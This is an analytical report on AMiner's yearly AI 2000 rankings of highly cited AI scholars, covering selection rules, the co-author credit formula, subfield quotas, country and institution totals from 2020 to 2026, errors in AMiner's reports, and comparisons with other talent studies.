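# AMiner's AI 2000 Most Influential Scholars Rankings: Method and Annual Results, 2020 to 2026

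## What the AI 2000 lists are and how scholars are selected

AI 2000 is a yearly ranking of highly cited researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and neighbouring parts of computer science. The team behind AMiner, an academic search and data-mining platform built at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has published it since 2020. Each edition has 100 places in each of 20 subfields, such as machine learning, robotics and databases, for a total of 2,000. Software selects the scholars by counting citations to their papers from roughly the previous ten years. Experts advise on which conferences and journals count, but they do not choose the scholars.

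AMiner also counts the places by country and employer, and treats the totals as a measure of where the world's leading AI researchers work. The totals depend a good deal on the selection rules, including what counts as AI and how co-authors share credit for a paper.

### AMiner and the issuing bodies

In its press release for the first AI 2000 list, AMiner said that its system started in 2006 and that its index covered more than 270 million publications by 133 million researchers.

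The first report, AMiner's *AI 2000 人工智能全球 2000 位最具影响力学者* (2020), meaning "AI 2000: the world's 2,000 most influential scholars in artificial intelligence", came out in January 2020. Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence issued it with a joint research centre for knowledge and intelligence that the university shares with the Chinese Academy of Engineering. In March 2020 AMiner published a longer version under the same title, with revised figures.

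Other organisations soon joined AMiner in this work. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence co-organised a companion report on women in March 2020. AMiner's *Report of AI 2000 Most Influential Scholar Award* (2021) names the academy as a partner in issuing the list, and the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence helped to organise the report. The academy was a partner again when the third list appeared on 25 January 2022, according to AMiner's analysis of that year's results, *2022 年全球最具影响力人工智能学者（AI 2000）分析报告* (2022).

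Zhipu, a Beijing AI firm now also known as Z.ai, has been involved from the start. It provided technical support for the 2020 list, and by 2022 it was describing a new version of AMiner as its own product. Recent announcements no longer mention Tsinghua. The University of Hong Kong credits the list to "the AMiner team at Z.AI" in both *Professor Reynold C.K. Cheng Named to 2025 AI 2000 Global Artificial Intelligence* and *Prof.Reynold Named 2026 AI 2000 Most Influential Scholar Honorable Mention in Database*.

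### Two award titles and two meanings of "2,000"

The top 10 scholars in each subfield receive the title "AI 2000 Most Influential Scholar", and those ranked 11 to 100 receive an "Honorable Mention". That makes about 200 winners and 1,800 honorable mentions a year. The numbers are approximate because scholars can tie. In 2020, AMiner named 15 winners in computer systems and 11 in the Internet of Things.

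The "2000" in the name originally referred to the number of winners AMiner planned to select over ten years. In 2020, it planned to choose ten winners in each of 20 subfields every year, for a total of 2,000 by 2029, not counting honorable mentions. Coincidentally, 100 places in each of 20 subfields also come to 2,000, so the two figures are easy to confuse. In its March 2020 report, AMiner announced 200 winners but gave the number of honorable mentions as 2,000 in one place and 1,800 in another.

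Ten editions will award about 2,000 titles to a much smaller group of people, because consecutive editions draw on mostly the same years of papers and AMiner does not exclude past winners. Seven of the ten winners in machine learning in 2020 won again in 2021, as did eight of the ten in computer vision. One chip researcher reports three wins in a row, from 2021 to 2023, on a personal web page titled *AI 2000 World‘s Most Influential Scholars*. Later descriptions of the project differ from the original plan. For the 2025 edition, HKU described AI 2000 as a project that identifies the 2,000 most influential scholars every year.

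The 2,000 places in a year's lists can go to fewer than 2,000 people, because the same scholar can rank in several subfields. AMiner's reports call each place a "person-time". After removing duplicates, AMiner counted 1,833 people in 2020, 1,651 in 2021 and 1,898 in 2022. The 2021 count was low because 278 scholars ranked in more than one subfield that year, up from 149 the year before. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal held five places. He won the top title in machine learning and in natural language processing, and received honorable mentions in computer vision, speech recognition and classic AI. All five places count toward the totals for his country and university.

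The companion list, Women in AI, is extracted from the main list rather than ranked separately. AMiner's *人工智能全球最具影响力女性学者报告* (2020), a report on the most influential women in the field, identified 179 women among the 1,833 people listed that year, or about one in ten. Women held 26 of the 100 places in human–computer interaction but only two of the 100 in machine learning. Meredith Ringel Morris of Microsoft was the only woman ranked first in a subfield in 2020, in human–computer interaction. AMiner estimated that 101 of the 179 were 45 or younger, based partly on the date of each scholar's first paper. It classed 43 of the women as Chinese-origin scholars, 11 of whom worked in China.

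### From subfields to citations

Selection starts with the 20 subfields. AMiner's stated difficulty was that neither industry nor academia had an agreed definition of AI. It therefore consulted the subject classifications of three professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the China Computer Federation (CCF) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, and took advice from experts. The result covers a large part of computer science:

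- machine learning, robotics, computer vision, classic AI, speech recognition, knowledge engineering and natural language processing
- databases, visualization, data mining, multimedia, human–computer interaction, computer graphics, and information retrieval and recommendation
- chip technology, theory of computation, the Internet of Things, computer networks, security and privacy, and computer systems

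Many people on the list would not describe themselves as AI researchers. The first three names in theory of computation in 2020 were Craig Gentry, Brent Waters and Amit Sahai, all best known for cryptography. In the Internet of Things field, one of the two qualifying journals covers wireless communications in general.

AMiner next chooses the venues, which are the conferences and journals whose papers count. It starts from the A-grade venues in the CCF's catalogue and from the ACM's classification, then asks specialists about newer ones. Most subfields have two or three venues. In 2020, machine learning had the conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, while speech recognition and multimedia had one conference each. Only four of the 44 venues that year were journals. Papers published in *Nature* or released only as preprints don't add to a scholar's score, even if they are famous.

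The venue list has changed over time. In 2021 AMiner added two journals, one in machine learning and one in computer vision, and three conferences on computer architecture and high-performance computing. It gave the new total as 49, but the published table has only 48 entries. The missing one is almost certainly AAAI, a large general AI conference that was in the 2020 table. By 2025 the total was back to 44, and in 2026 it was 48.

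AMiner then collects every paper that these venues published within the window. The window moves forward each year, and this alone can remove people from the list. In the 2020 database ranking, seven Google engineers tied for second place. They had co-written a single 2010 paper on Pregel, a system for processing very large graphs. The 2021 window began in 2011, so the paper no longer counted, and none of the seven was among that year's winners.

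Once the papers are collected, AMiner uses its own automatic system to decide which papers under the same or similar names belong to one person, a step called name disambiguation. This is hard because many researchers share a name and some appear under several versions of their own. For example, AMiner listed one speech researcher as "Deng Li" in 2020 and as "Li Deng" in 2021. If the system treats two people as one, their combined citations may place a nonexistent scholar on the list. It may also leave out a scholar who should qualify by dividing that person's citations between two profiles.

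Finally, AMiner takes citation counts from Google Scholar and ranks authors within each subfield. The cut-off was 31 December 2019 for the first edition and 29 March 2021 for the second. Only papers from the chosen venues count, but the citations to them can come from any work that Google Scholar indexes.

The table below shows the scale of each edition. The 2022 window comes from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) announcement *Prof. LI, Hongsheng recognized as 2022 AI 2000 Most Influential Scholar*, and the 2023 and 2024 windows come from HKU notices. Later HKU notices give the totals for 2025 and 2026, and CUHK (2025) confirms the 2025 window.

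| Edition | Papers from | Venues | Papers | Authors | People listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2009–2019 | 44 | 140,377 | 291,634 | 1,833 |
| 2021 | 2011–2020 | 49 | 178,254 | 204,483 | 1,651 |
| 2022 | 2012–2021 | – | – | – | 1,898 |
| 2023 | 2013–2022 | – | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 2014–2023 | – | – | – | – |
| 2025 | 2015–2024 | 44 | 258,760 | 293,909 | – |
| 2026 | 2016–2025 | 48 | 291,877 | 457,356 | – |

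The 2023 scholar ranking probably used the same 44 venues as the first AI 2000 list. This is inferred from AMiner's ranking of innovative AI cities, whose rules, *全球人工智能最具创新力城市评选规则*, list those 44 venues for papers from 2013 to 2022.

The author totals are a poor guide to how fast the field is growing. In 2020 and 2021 they equal the sum of the figures for the 20 subfields, so someone who published in three subfields is counted three times. They also change out of proportion to the number of papers. Between 2020 and 2021, papers rose by 27% while authors fell by 30%. Between 2025 and 2026, papers rose by 13% and authors by 56%. A change in how AMiner distinguishes authors with the same name could produce swings like these, but AMiner's 2021 report does not explain the first and HKU's notice does not explain the second.

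### How co-authors share the credit

Most papers in these venues have several authors, so any citation ranking needs a rule for dividing the credit. AMiner published one in its 2021 report. A sole author receives all of a paper's citations. On a paper with *n* authors, where *n* is at least two, the author in position *k* receives this share:

share = (1/*d*) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*n* − 1) + 1/2)

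Here *d* equals *k* for everyone except the last author, for whom *d* is 2. The denominator makes the shares add up to 100%. The second author gets half the first author's share, the third gets a third of it, and so on, except that the last author gets the same share as the second. This fits the common practice in computer science of listing the person who did most of the work first and the head of the laboratory last.

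For a paper with four authors and 7,000 citations, the denominator is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/2, or 7/3. The first author's share is 1 divided by 7/3, or 3/7, which gives 3,000 citations. The second author receives 1,500, the third 1,000 and the last 1,500.

The rule works less well where authors do not follow that habit. In theory of computation, authors usually list themselves alphabetically, so the formula gives extra credit to people whose surnames come early in the alphabet, and some to those at the very end.

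AMiner printed no formula in 2020, and the results suggest that it used none. In multimedia that year, Trevor Darrell of Berkeley came first and seven people tied for second. All eight were co-authors of one very highly cited paper, on the deep-learning software Caffe. Giving each co-author the paper's full citation count would explain the exact tie, and Darrell's other work would explain his lead. In 2021 the tie was replaced by separate ranks. Yangqing Jia, the paper's first author, moved up to first place, and Darrell, its last author, came second. Four of the others followed in the order in which their names appear on the paper, with scholars from outside the group in between. This is an inference from published rankings, and it does not fit perfectly, because the paper's second author should have benefited from it as much as Darrell but is missing from the 2021 winners. Some other subfields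 also have ties in their 2021 lists, but these are in exactly the same positions as the year before, which looks more like leftover rank numbers than real ties.

If the inference is right, the 2020 list credited anyone named on a very successful paper, even the ninth of ten authors, whereas the 2021 list favoured first authors. Some of the movement between the two years would then come from the change of rule, in addition to any change in the research.

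It is unclear whether AMiner kept the weights after 2021. Its 2022 report gave no formula. *2024 AI 2000 Most Influential Scholar Honorable Mention in Information Retrieval*, a notice from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU), describes a ranking by citation count and does not mention weights. By then AMiner had added other measures. The chip researcher with three consecutive wins lists three ranks for 2023, eighth for "citation", fourth for "contribution" and second for "rising star". The same page mentions a fourth measure named after CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments by their publications, but defines none of them. The extra measures probably do not decide the award, since eighth place for citations is enough for a top-10 title and PolyU also describes the award in terms of citations.

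These measures belong to what AMiner now calls its AI Open Index, a family of rankings covering scholars, venues, cities and institutions. AMiner warns readers not to treat the index's rankings as an argument for letting metrics decide the direction of research.

### The effect of equal quotas

Every subfield gets 100 places, however many people work in it, which strongly affects who gets listed. The figures below are for 2021. AMiner counted anyone with a paper in one of the subfield's venues as a candidate.

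| Subfield | Papers | Candidates | Share listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer systems | 606 | 1,259 | 7.9% |
| Theory of computation | 2,088 | 1,800 | 5.6% |
| Knowledge engineering | 3,704 | 3,568 | 2.8% |
| Natural language processing | 11,350 | 8,044 | 1.2% |
| Computer vision | 22,853 | 19,366 | 0.5% |
| Machine learning | 20,521 | 21,646 | 0.5% |

A candidate in computer systems was about 17 times as likely to make the list as one in machine learning. If AMiner had divided the 2,000 places in proportion to the number of candidates in each field, computer systems would have received about 12 and machine learning about 212.

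The choice of venues explains part of the contrast. Computer systems had only two conferences, both highly selective, so its pool of candidates was small and strong before any ranking began. Its listing rate of 7.9% therefore does not show that the standard was low. The gap in citations is harder to discount. In 2021 the scholars listed in computer vision had about 2.5 million citations combined, while those in knowledge engineering had 47,769, though this difference also partly reflects how many people work in each field and cite one another.

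There is a reasonable case for equal quotas. Without them, computer vision and machine learning would dominate the list, and a leading database researcher would have little chance of appearing. Choosing 100 names from within databases is a sensible way to show readers who matters in that field.

Adding up a country's places is a problem because each subfield supplies 5% of all places, regardless of its size or its importance to current AI systems. A place in knowledge engineering counts as much as one in machine learning. A country with many strong machine learning researchers soon reaches the limit of 100 places in that subfield, while one with strengths in several smaller subfields can collect places in each of them.

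## Country and institution results from 2020 to 2026

Scholars working in the United States held more than half of all places in each of the first three editions, with China second. The American lead narrowed from more than six times China's total to about five times. The available results for 2025 and 2026 count scholars of Chinese origin instead of giving totals by country. Those working in China hold roughly twice as many places as in 2022.

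| Edition | United States | China | Chinese-origin scholars worldwide | Of these, working in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,244 (62.2%) | 196 (9.8%) | 550 | – |
| 2021 | 1,163 (58.2%) | 223 (11.2%) | 553 | – |
| 2022 | 1,146 (57.3%) | 232 (11.6%) | 628 | about 232 |
| 2023 | – | – | – | – |
| 2024 | – | – | – | more than half |
| 2025 | – | – | 731 | 392 |
| 2026 | – | – | 840 | 468 |

All figures are places. A dash marks a missing figure, which AMiner may nevertheless have published.

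### What a country's total counts

AMiner assigns scholars to countries by the location of their current employer, regardless of their nationality or where they did the research, according to its March 2020 report, *AI 2000 Most Influential Scholar Award*.

The 2015 paper on ResNet, a design that made it practical to train much deeper image-recognition networks, shows the effect. Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun wrote it at Microsoft Research in Beijing. In 2021 they took first, third, fourth and fifth place in computer vision. Kaiming He worked for Facebook in the US by then, so AMiner counted his first place for the US and the other three places for China.

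China's total includes Hong Kong. Qiang Yang, who came first in classic AI in 2020, appears under China, and AMiner called Yang a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in that year's press release.

The same press release gives China 9.4% of the 2020 list, while the report gives 9.8%. Both are right, because the report counts places and the press release counts people. China had 196 of the 2,000 places, or 9.8%, and 173 of the 1,833 people, or 9.4%. (The press release prints 174 people, but that would round to 9.5%.) The US had 62.2% of the places and 61.4% of the people.

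AMiner was less careful to distinguish places from scholars in 2021, when its press release, carried by ACN Newswire, referred to China's 223 places as 223 scholars.

### Changes between 2020 and 2022

The US lost 98 places over these two years, 81 of them in 2021, while China gained 36. AMiner also published its formula for dividing citations among co-authors in 2021, so a change of method may explain part of the US loss.

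AMiner's *Analysis Report Of The World's Most Influential AI Scholar (AI 2000)* (January 2022) mistakenly reported that the number of US places had grown by an average of 1.02% a year since 2020. Its calculation starts from 1,123 places in 2020, but the 2020 report gives 1,244. Starting from 1,244, the number fell by about 4% a year. The 1,123 figure is close to the 1,125 people AMiner counted in the US in 2020, so AMiner may have compared the number of people in 2020 with the number of places in a later year. AMiner's 2021 report had already recorded a 6.5% fall.

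Other countries had much smaller totals. The 2022 analysis gives these figures for the next three:

| Country | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 80 | 84 | 115 |
| Germany | 113 | 98 | 90 |
| Canada | 68 | 74 | 56 |

Switzerland followed in 2022 with 38 places, Singapore with 30, France and Italy with 24 each, and Japan with 23. Italy and Japan had replaced Australia and Israel in the top ten. The number of countries with at least one place rose from 37 in 2020 to 43 in 2022.

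AMiner singled out the UK's gain of 31 places in one year as worth watching. Some of the gain may come from labelling. In 2021 AMiner listed David Silver and Karen Simonyan under the US, although both worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. DeepMind had 32 places in 2022, so counting its London staff under the UK could account for much of the rise. This is only a guess, since AMiner's 2022 table of institutions still marks DeepMind as American.

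AMiner described the 2022 results as an emerging pattern of "one superpower, one strong power", meaning the US and China, and expected the US to stay first for a long time. The figures fit this description of the US well, but singling out China as the strong power depends on counting European countries separately. In 2020 the European Union had 307 people on the list and China had 173. Even in 2022, China's total was much closer to Britain's than to America's.

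Singapore and Switzerland both had more places per head than the US. AMiner pointed out that the UK had a tenth as many places as the US with a fifth of the population, so it had only half as many per head.

### Strengths by subfield

In 2022, the US had the most places in 18 of the 20 subfields, and China led in the other two, multimedia and the Internet of Things. The table gives the number of places out of 100, ordered by China's total.

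| Subfield (2022) | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Multimedia | 31 | 36 |
| Classic AI | 42 | 32 |
| Internet of Things | 26 | 29 |
| Data mining | 62 | 17 |
| Databases | 59 | 15 |
| Computer vision | 65 | 14 |
| Computer networks | 80 | 12 |
| Chip technology | 53 | 12 |
| Speech recognition | 67 | 10 |
| Information retrieval and recommendation | 58 | 9 |
| Visualization | 53 | 7 |
| Natural language processing | 77 | 6 |
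| Robotics | 47 | 6 |
| Computer graphics | 62 | 6 |
| Computer systems | 81 | 6 |
| Machine learning | 59 | 5 |
| Security and privacy | 66 | 5 |
| Knowledge engineering | 32 | 3 |
| Human–computer interaction | 60 | 1 |
| Theory of computation | 66 | 1 |

Multimedia, classic AI and the Internet of Things accounted for 97 of China's 232 places, or 42%. China was much weaker in machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing, the subfields closest to today's large AI models. The US had 201 of the 300 places in those three and China had 25, a ratio of eight to one, compared with five to one across the whole list. AMiner concluded that China's top talent was thin in the 11 subfields where the country had fewer than ten places, including machine learning and robotics.

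The gap in machine learning looked even wider when measured by citations. In 2021, AMiner counted about 1.62 million citations for the listed machine learning scholars in the US, 439,000 for those in Canada, 239,000 for those in the UK and 57,000 for those in China. Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, alone had about 221,000. These totals depend heavily on a few famous papers, so they are a poor measure of how many good researchers a country has.

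The US had the top-ranked scholar in 16 of the 20 subfields in 2021, up from 14 in 2020, even though its total number of places fell. In the other four subfields, the top-ranked scholars were Rui Zhang (National University of Singapore) in the Internet of Things, Alex Graves (listed under Canada) in speech recognition, Yangqing Jia (Alibaba, China) in multimedia, and Heiko Paulheim (University of Mannheim) in knowledge engineering.

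China did best at the top of the rankings in Classic AI. Christian Szegedy of Google came first in 2021, but six of the ten winners worked in China. Tsinghua University had seven of the subfield's 100 places, more than any other institution. It also led in the Internet of Things with only four, which shows that leading a subfield can mean very little when places are spread so widely across institutions.

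### Companies and universities

Google had the most places in each of the first three editions. In 2020 it had 185, including 29 top-ten awards, and was the leading institution in ten subfields. Its largest group was in machine learning, with 33 places. The 2020 press release again counts people rather than places, listing 162 at Google, 81 at Microsoft, 48 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and 24 at Tsinghua.

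The next table shows how the leading institutions changed between 2021 and 2022, in places.

| Institution | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 135 | 181 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 65 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 65 | 44 |
| MIT | 64 | 47 |
| Stanford University | 61 | 41 |
| University of California, Berkeley | 55 | 27 |
| Meta (Facebook) | 51 | 87 |
| University of Washington | 45 | 28 |
| Tsinghua University | 39 | 20 |
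| Alibaba | 10 | 14 |
| DeepMind | outside top 20 | 32 |
| Apple | outside top 20 | 31 |
| Amazon | outside top 20 | 28 |

The number of companies in the top 20 rose from three to eight, and their combined places rose from 266 to 456. The number of universities fell from 17 to 12, and their combined places fell from 573 to 308. AMiner took this as evidence that the leading AI companies, above all Google, had become much better at attracting talent.

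The direction of the change is plausible, but its size is hard to believe. All 12 universities in the 2022 top 20 held fewer places than in 2021, yet the two editions were only about ten months apart, and researchers do not change jobs that fast. AMiner may have updated old employer records, for instance by moving former doctoral students to the companies they had joined. The 2022 list also had far fewer scholars with places in several subfields, which would have substantially reduced the total of a university with a few such professors. Google gained 46 places in 2022, recovering most of the 50 it had lost in 2021.

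Tsinghua's results are just as unstable. It fell from 9th place to 13th, although it remained the top Chinese institution. AMiner named ten newcomers among Tsinghua's 20 places in 2022, including Jiezhong Qiu, a 29-year-old doctoral student. At most ten places went to people already on the list, so Tsinghua lost at least 29 of its 39 places from 2021. Each edition covers ten years of papers, and the two share nine of those years. That much turnover probably has more to do with AMiner's data than with changes at the university.

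Alibaba rose from 40th to 20th by gaining four more places on the list. Outside the top ten, a small change in the number of places can move an institution many ranks.

Later figures for institutions come mostly from the universities themselves. HKU Engineering (2025), for example, reported that nine of its scholars were on the 2025 list. One of them, Chao Huang, ranked in both data mining and information retrieval.

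### Chinese-origin scholars and the 2026 results

AMiner's country totals leave out Chinese-origin scholars working abroad, whom its reports count separately. In 2022, Chinese-origin scholars held 628 places, 31% of the list. About 49% of those places went to scholars working in the US, 37% to those in China, 3% each to those in Singapore and the UK, and 2% to those in Canada.

AMiner concluded that the US had absorbed half of the world's top Chinese-origin AI talent. By the same figures, Chinese-origin scholars held about 308 of the 1,146 American places, more than a quarter. The American lead in the country table therefore came partly from scholars whom AMiner also describes as a valuable talent resource for China. AMiner does not explain in its report how it decides who is of Chinese origin.

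On 28 July, CNR (2026), the website of China's national radio broadcaster, carried a *Beijing Daily* article on AMiner's 2026 report. The article gives Chinese-origin scholars 840 places, or 42% of the list, up from 731 in 2025. Of the 840, 468 belonged to scholars in China and 372 to scholars abroad. Those in China had first outnumbered those abroad in 2024.

The increase since 2022 came entirely from scholars working in China, whose places rose from about 232 to 468. The number abroad fell from about 396 in 2022 to 339 in 2025, then rose to 372. These figures cannot show how many people moved back to China, because the same change would occur if researchers who had always worked there became more highly cited.

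The 468 places may not be China's full total, since scholars of other origins can also work at Chinese universities or companies. The difference is probably small. In 2022, scholars of Chinese origin working in China held about 232 places, or 37% of the 628 Chinese-origin places, and China's total for all scholars was also 232. The 2026 article gives Beijing 177 places, or 37% of the national total, which implies a total between 466 and 485. China's share of the 2026 list was therefore probably 23% or 24%, about twice its share in 2022.

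Beijing had 177 places, almost as many as all of China had in 2020. The number of places in Guangdong, the southern province that includes Shenzhen, rose 67.7% from 2025.

The US was probably still ahead of China in 2026, but without a US total for that year, it is unclear how far China has closed the gap. If the US had lost one place for every place China gained after 2022, it would still have had about 910, nearly twice China's total. It may also have lost places to other countries, but it would have had to lose several hundred more to fall to second place.

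上海科技发展研究中心's *需关注上海 AI 顶尖人才的学术化倾向与产业界缺位* (2024), a policy brief from a Shanghai research centre about the city's lack of top AI talent in industry, analysed 100 leading scholars in AMiner's database as of February 2024. It found 71 in the US and 11 in China. This selection is too different from the full list of 2,000 places to fill the gap in the table, but it suggests the US was still far ahead among the most prominent names.

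According to CNR, institutions in China published 91,199 papers in AMiner's chosen venues over the ten years to 2025, and China ranked first over a full ten-year window for the first time. In 2025, it published 23,220 of the 48,860 papers worldwide, or 48%. Its share over the decade was about 31%, if the total is the 291,877 papers HKU gives for the 2026 edition.

Growth in papers takes years to affect the scholar rankings, because a paper published in 2025 has had little time to collect citations. In 2021 AMiner described China as the most active country in AI research, based on recent papers, but China held only 11.2% of the places that year. Paper totals also give large subfields more weight than the rankings do. Machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing accounted for about 40% of the papers in the 2026 data, but AMiner's equal quotas give them only 15% of the places.

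## How far the counts can be trusted, and what other counts show

AMiner's reports contain careless mistakes, but the ones outsiders can check are too small to change the order of the countries. AMiner's choice of what to count matters much more. Other studies also find that China has been gaining on the United States, and one based on who wrote recent conference papers already puts China ahead.

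### Errors in the reports

The appendix to the 2021 report, which names each subfield's winners, contains some strange mistakes. Under information retrieval, AMiner recorded W. Bruce Croft as a woman in South Korea and Chengxiang Zhai as working in Qatar. Croft is a man with a faculty page at the University of Massachusetts Amherst (*W. Bruce Croft*). Zhai was a professor at the University of Illinois (Seidlitz 2021, *Gerard Salton Award Provides Opportunity for Zhai to Reflect Before Looking Forward*).

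The wrong details come from the previous year's list. In 2020, AMiner gave first place to Haewoon Kwak, in Qatar, and second place to Sue Bok Moon, a woman in South Korea. Someone seems to have put the 2021 names over the 2020 ones without updating the other columns. As a result, Jure Leskovec of Stanford is listed under Japan and Jon Kleinberg of Cornell under Singapore. The genders match the 2020 list in all ten rows, and the countries match in nine. The Chinese and English versions share the error, so it did not arise in translation.

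The mix-up probably did not affect the country totals. In the main text of the same report, AMiner places Zhai at Illinois and says that no woman reached the top ten in information retrieval. Both statements contradict the appendix, which suggests that the analysts used a different file. Even if the totals had included all ten rows, the error would have changed at most ten of the 2,000 places, and the US led China by 940 places that year.

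Other errors are slips in the prose. AMiner put the citations of US machine learning scholars at "more than 160,000", but the chart beside the text gives 1,621,465, and AMiner credited Ilya Sutskever alone with 220,625. Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand, so the writer probably dropped a digit and wrote 16 units instead of 162. Similarly, AMiner wrote in the 2020 report that computer vision and machine learning each had more than 120,000 citations, but the report's table gives 1.47 million and 1.26 million.

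A heading in the 2021 report puts US citations in computer vision at about three times China's, but the report's figures give 2.2 times. AMiner also counted 1,501 men and 154 women among 1,651 people. These add up to 1,655, four too many, without including the scholars whose gender it did not know.

These mistakes are a good reason to check any single entry or sentence before quoting it. The totals are more reliable. According to AMiner, 217 scholars held two places in 2021, 55 held three, five held four and one held five. Removing the duplicates from the 2,000 places leaves 1,654 people, three more than AMiner's own figure of 1,651. In the 2022 results, the 20 subfield counts add up to the country totals of 1,146 for the US and 232 for China.

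Totals can add up even when the employer records behind them are wrong. The implausible swings in the institution rankings are a more serious reason for doubt than the appendix. The country figures are probably more reliable than the institution figures, because an outdated record that keeps a scholar at Stanford after a move to Google does not change the US total.

### What a ten-year citation count measures

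AMiner presents the lists as objective, fair and open, which is partly true. Software applies the same test to everyone, so no committee can favour its colleagues and nobody has to apply. AMiner publishes the venues and the cut-off dates, and in 2021 it published the formula for sharing credit among co-authors. But people chose the venues, the formula and the equal quotas for subfields, and the software applies those choices consistently whether or not they were good.

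Researchers often cite a paper because they have used something described in it, so citation counts favour people who build popular tools. All 15 winners in computer systems in 2020 had co-written a 2016 paper on TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software. In AMiner's figures for that year, the qualifying papers in computer systems averaged 847 citations each, compared with 39 in knowledge engineering.

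Mike Bostock, who created D3, a tool for drawing charts on web pages, came first in visualization in 2021. His h-index was only 11, meaning that 11 of his papers had at least 11 citations each. This was the lowest h-index among the 20 first-placed scholars. Making a tool that thousands of researchers rely on is a different kind of influence from producing a long series of discoveries.

Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so the list is also slow to include new researchers and to reflect recent changes in where the best work is done.

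The rankings do not count unpublished company work, which has become a larger part of the field. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), attributes 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 to companies. Yet industry's papers among the year's 100 most cited fell from 17 in 2021 to six in 2024. Someone who improves a commercial model and publishes nothing can rank only through earlier papers. This omission may understate the US more than China, since Stanford HAI names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the developers that no longer disclose basic details of their largest models.

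The ranking also depends on AMiner's name disambiguation, and the published h-indexes give some reason to doubt its accuracy. An h-index normally can't fall, because papers don't lose citations. But between the 2020 and 2021 reports, Jimmy Ba's fell from 12 to 6 and Jeff Donahue's from 47 to 26, while Xiangyu Zhang's tripled from 18 to 54. The most likely explanation is that AMiner moved papers between people with similar names.

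The ranking uses only papers from the chosen venues, so a scholar's rank can be right even if their h-index is wrong. But both depend on matching papers to the right people. This is especially hard for Chinese names, because many different names are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet, and mistakes could raise or lower China's total.

Neither the 2020 nor the 2021 rules include screening for self-citation, and the university notices about later editions mention none. This hardly matters for the most famous scholars, but it could matter in small subfields. The 100 scholars listed in knowledge engineering in 2021 averaged about 480 citations each, compared with about 25,000 in computer vision, so a few dozen self-citations might decide who makes the knowledge engineering list.

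Ranking by a different measure would also have produced a different list. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used papers from 2010 to 2021 to make three lists of the top 100 AI researchers in the US, one ranked by number of papers, one by citations and one by h-index. The lists overlapped only partly, and together they contained 217 different people. The most-cited researchers were also more likely than the others to work for companies, so ranking by citations may partly explain Google's strong showing in AI 2000.

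### Counting conference authors

*The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, does not use citations. It samples authors with papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, treats them as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers, and traces where they had studied and where they worked.

MacroPolo defined a researcher's origin as the country of their first degree. By that measure, China's share rose from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022. The US share in 2022 was 18%, according to ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025). But more of these researchers worked in the US than in any other country.

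*Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, the next edition in the series, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026), covers NeurIPS 2025. The share of authors working in China rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, while the US share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%. (These exact figures come from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.) Peking University replaced Google as the leading institution.

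The sample included more than 10,000 of the conference's 25,677 authors. According to Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, researchers had entered their own career histories on OpenReview, the website that NeurIPS uses for submissions. Ma and Yang processed the histories with AI tools and had people check the results. The two needed complete histories, so the shares could be off if researchers in one country fill in their profiles more often than those in another. The 2022 edition used a much smaller random sample, which might explain some of the change but is unlikely to explain a swing of more than 25 points in the gap between the two countries.

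The number of US-based NeurIPS authors probably rose even though the US share fell, because the conference accepted 5,823 papers in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2022. AI 2000, by contrast, has a fixed number of places, so a country can gain places only if others lose them.

### Counting highly cited people and papers

The list most similar to AI 2000 is Highly Cited Researchers, from the research data company Clarivate. It also ranks people by citations but covers all the sciences. For the 2026 edition, Clarivate selected 6,802 people for 7,090 places, according to the newspaper report *2026年度全球高被引科学家名单发布！中国内地位居第二，中国科学院登顶机构榜单* (王 and 宛, 2026). The US had 2,606 places (37%), mainland China had 1,484 (21%), and Britain was third with 520.

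Unlike AMiner's published rules, Clarivate's process includes checks for excessive self-citation, extremely prolific authors and abnormal patterns of publication or citation. The US still led and China came second after this screening. This supports AI 2000 only indirectly, because most of Clarivate's scientists work in other fields. For the same reason, it is probably a coincidence that mainland China's 21% is close to the 23% or 24% that China appears to hold on the 2026 AI 2000 list.

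Stanford HAI counts papers instead of people. It takes the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year and credits a country once for every paper with at least one author there. The US fell from 64 papers in 2021 to 46 in 2024, while China rose from 33 to 41. Stanford lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers in 2024. If it had included Hong Kong in China's total, as AMiner does, China would have had between 41 and 56 papers, depending on how many had authors in both places, and might have been ahead of the US.

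The next table puts the main results side by side. The AI 2000 figure for China in 2026 is an estimate.

| What was counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2000 places, 2022, by workplace | 57.3% | 11.6% |
| AI 2000 places, 2026, by workplace | – | 23–24% |
| NeurIPS authors, 2022, by workplace | 46.4% | 27.1% |
| NeurIPS authors, 2025, by workplace | 34.2% | 40.6% |
| NeurIPS authors, 2025, by first degree | 13% | 57% |
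| Highly Cited Researchers, 2026, all sciences | 37% | 21% (mainland) |
| 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 | 46 papers | 41 papers |
| Citations to all AI papers, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% |

### Why the results differ

The counts that cover AI in more than one year all show China rising, and those that also track the US show the US lead shrinking or disappearing. They differ mainly on how far this has gone.

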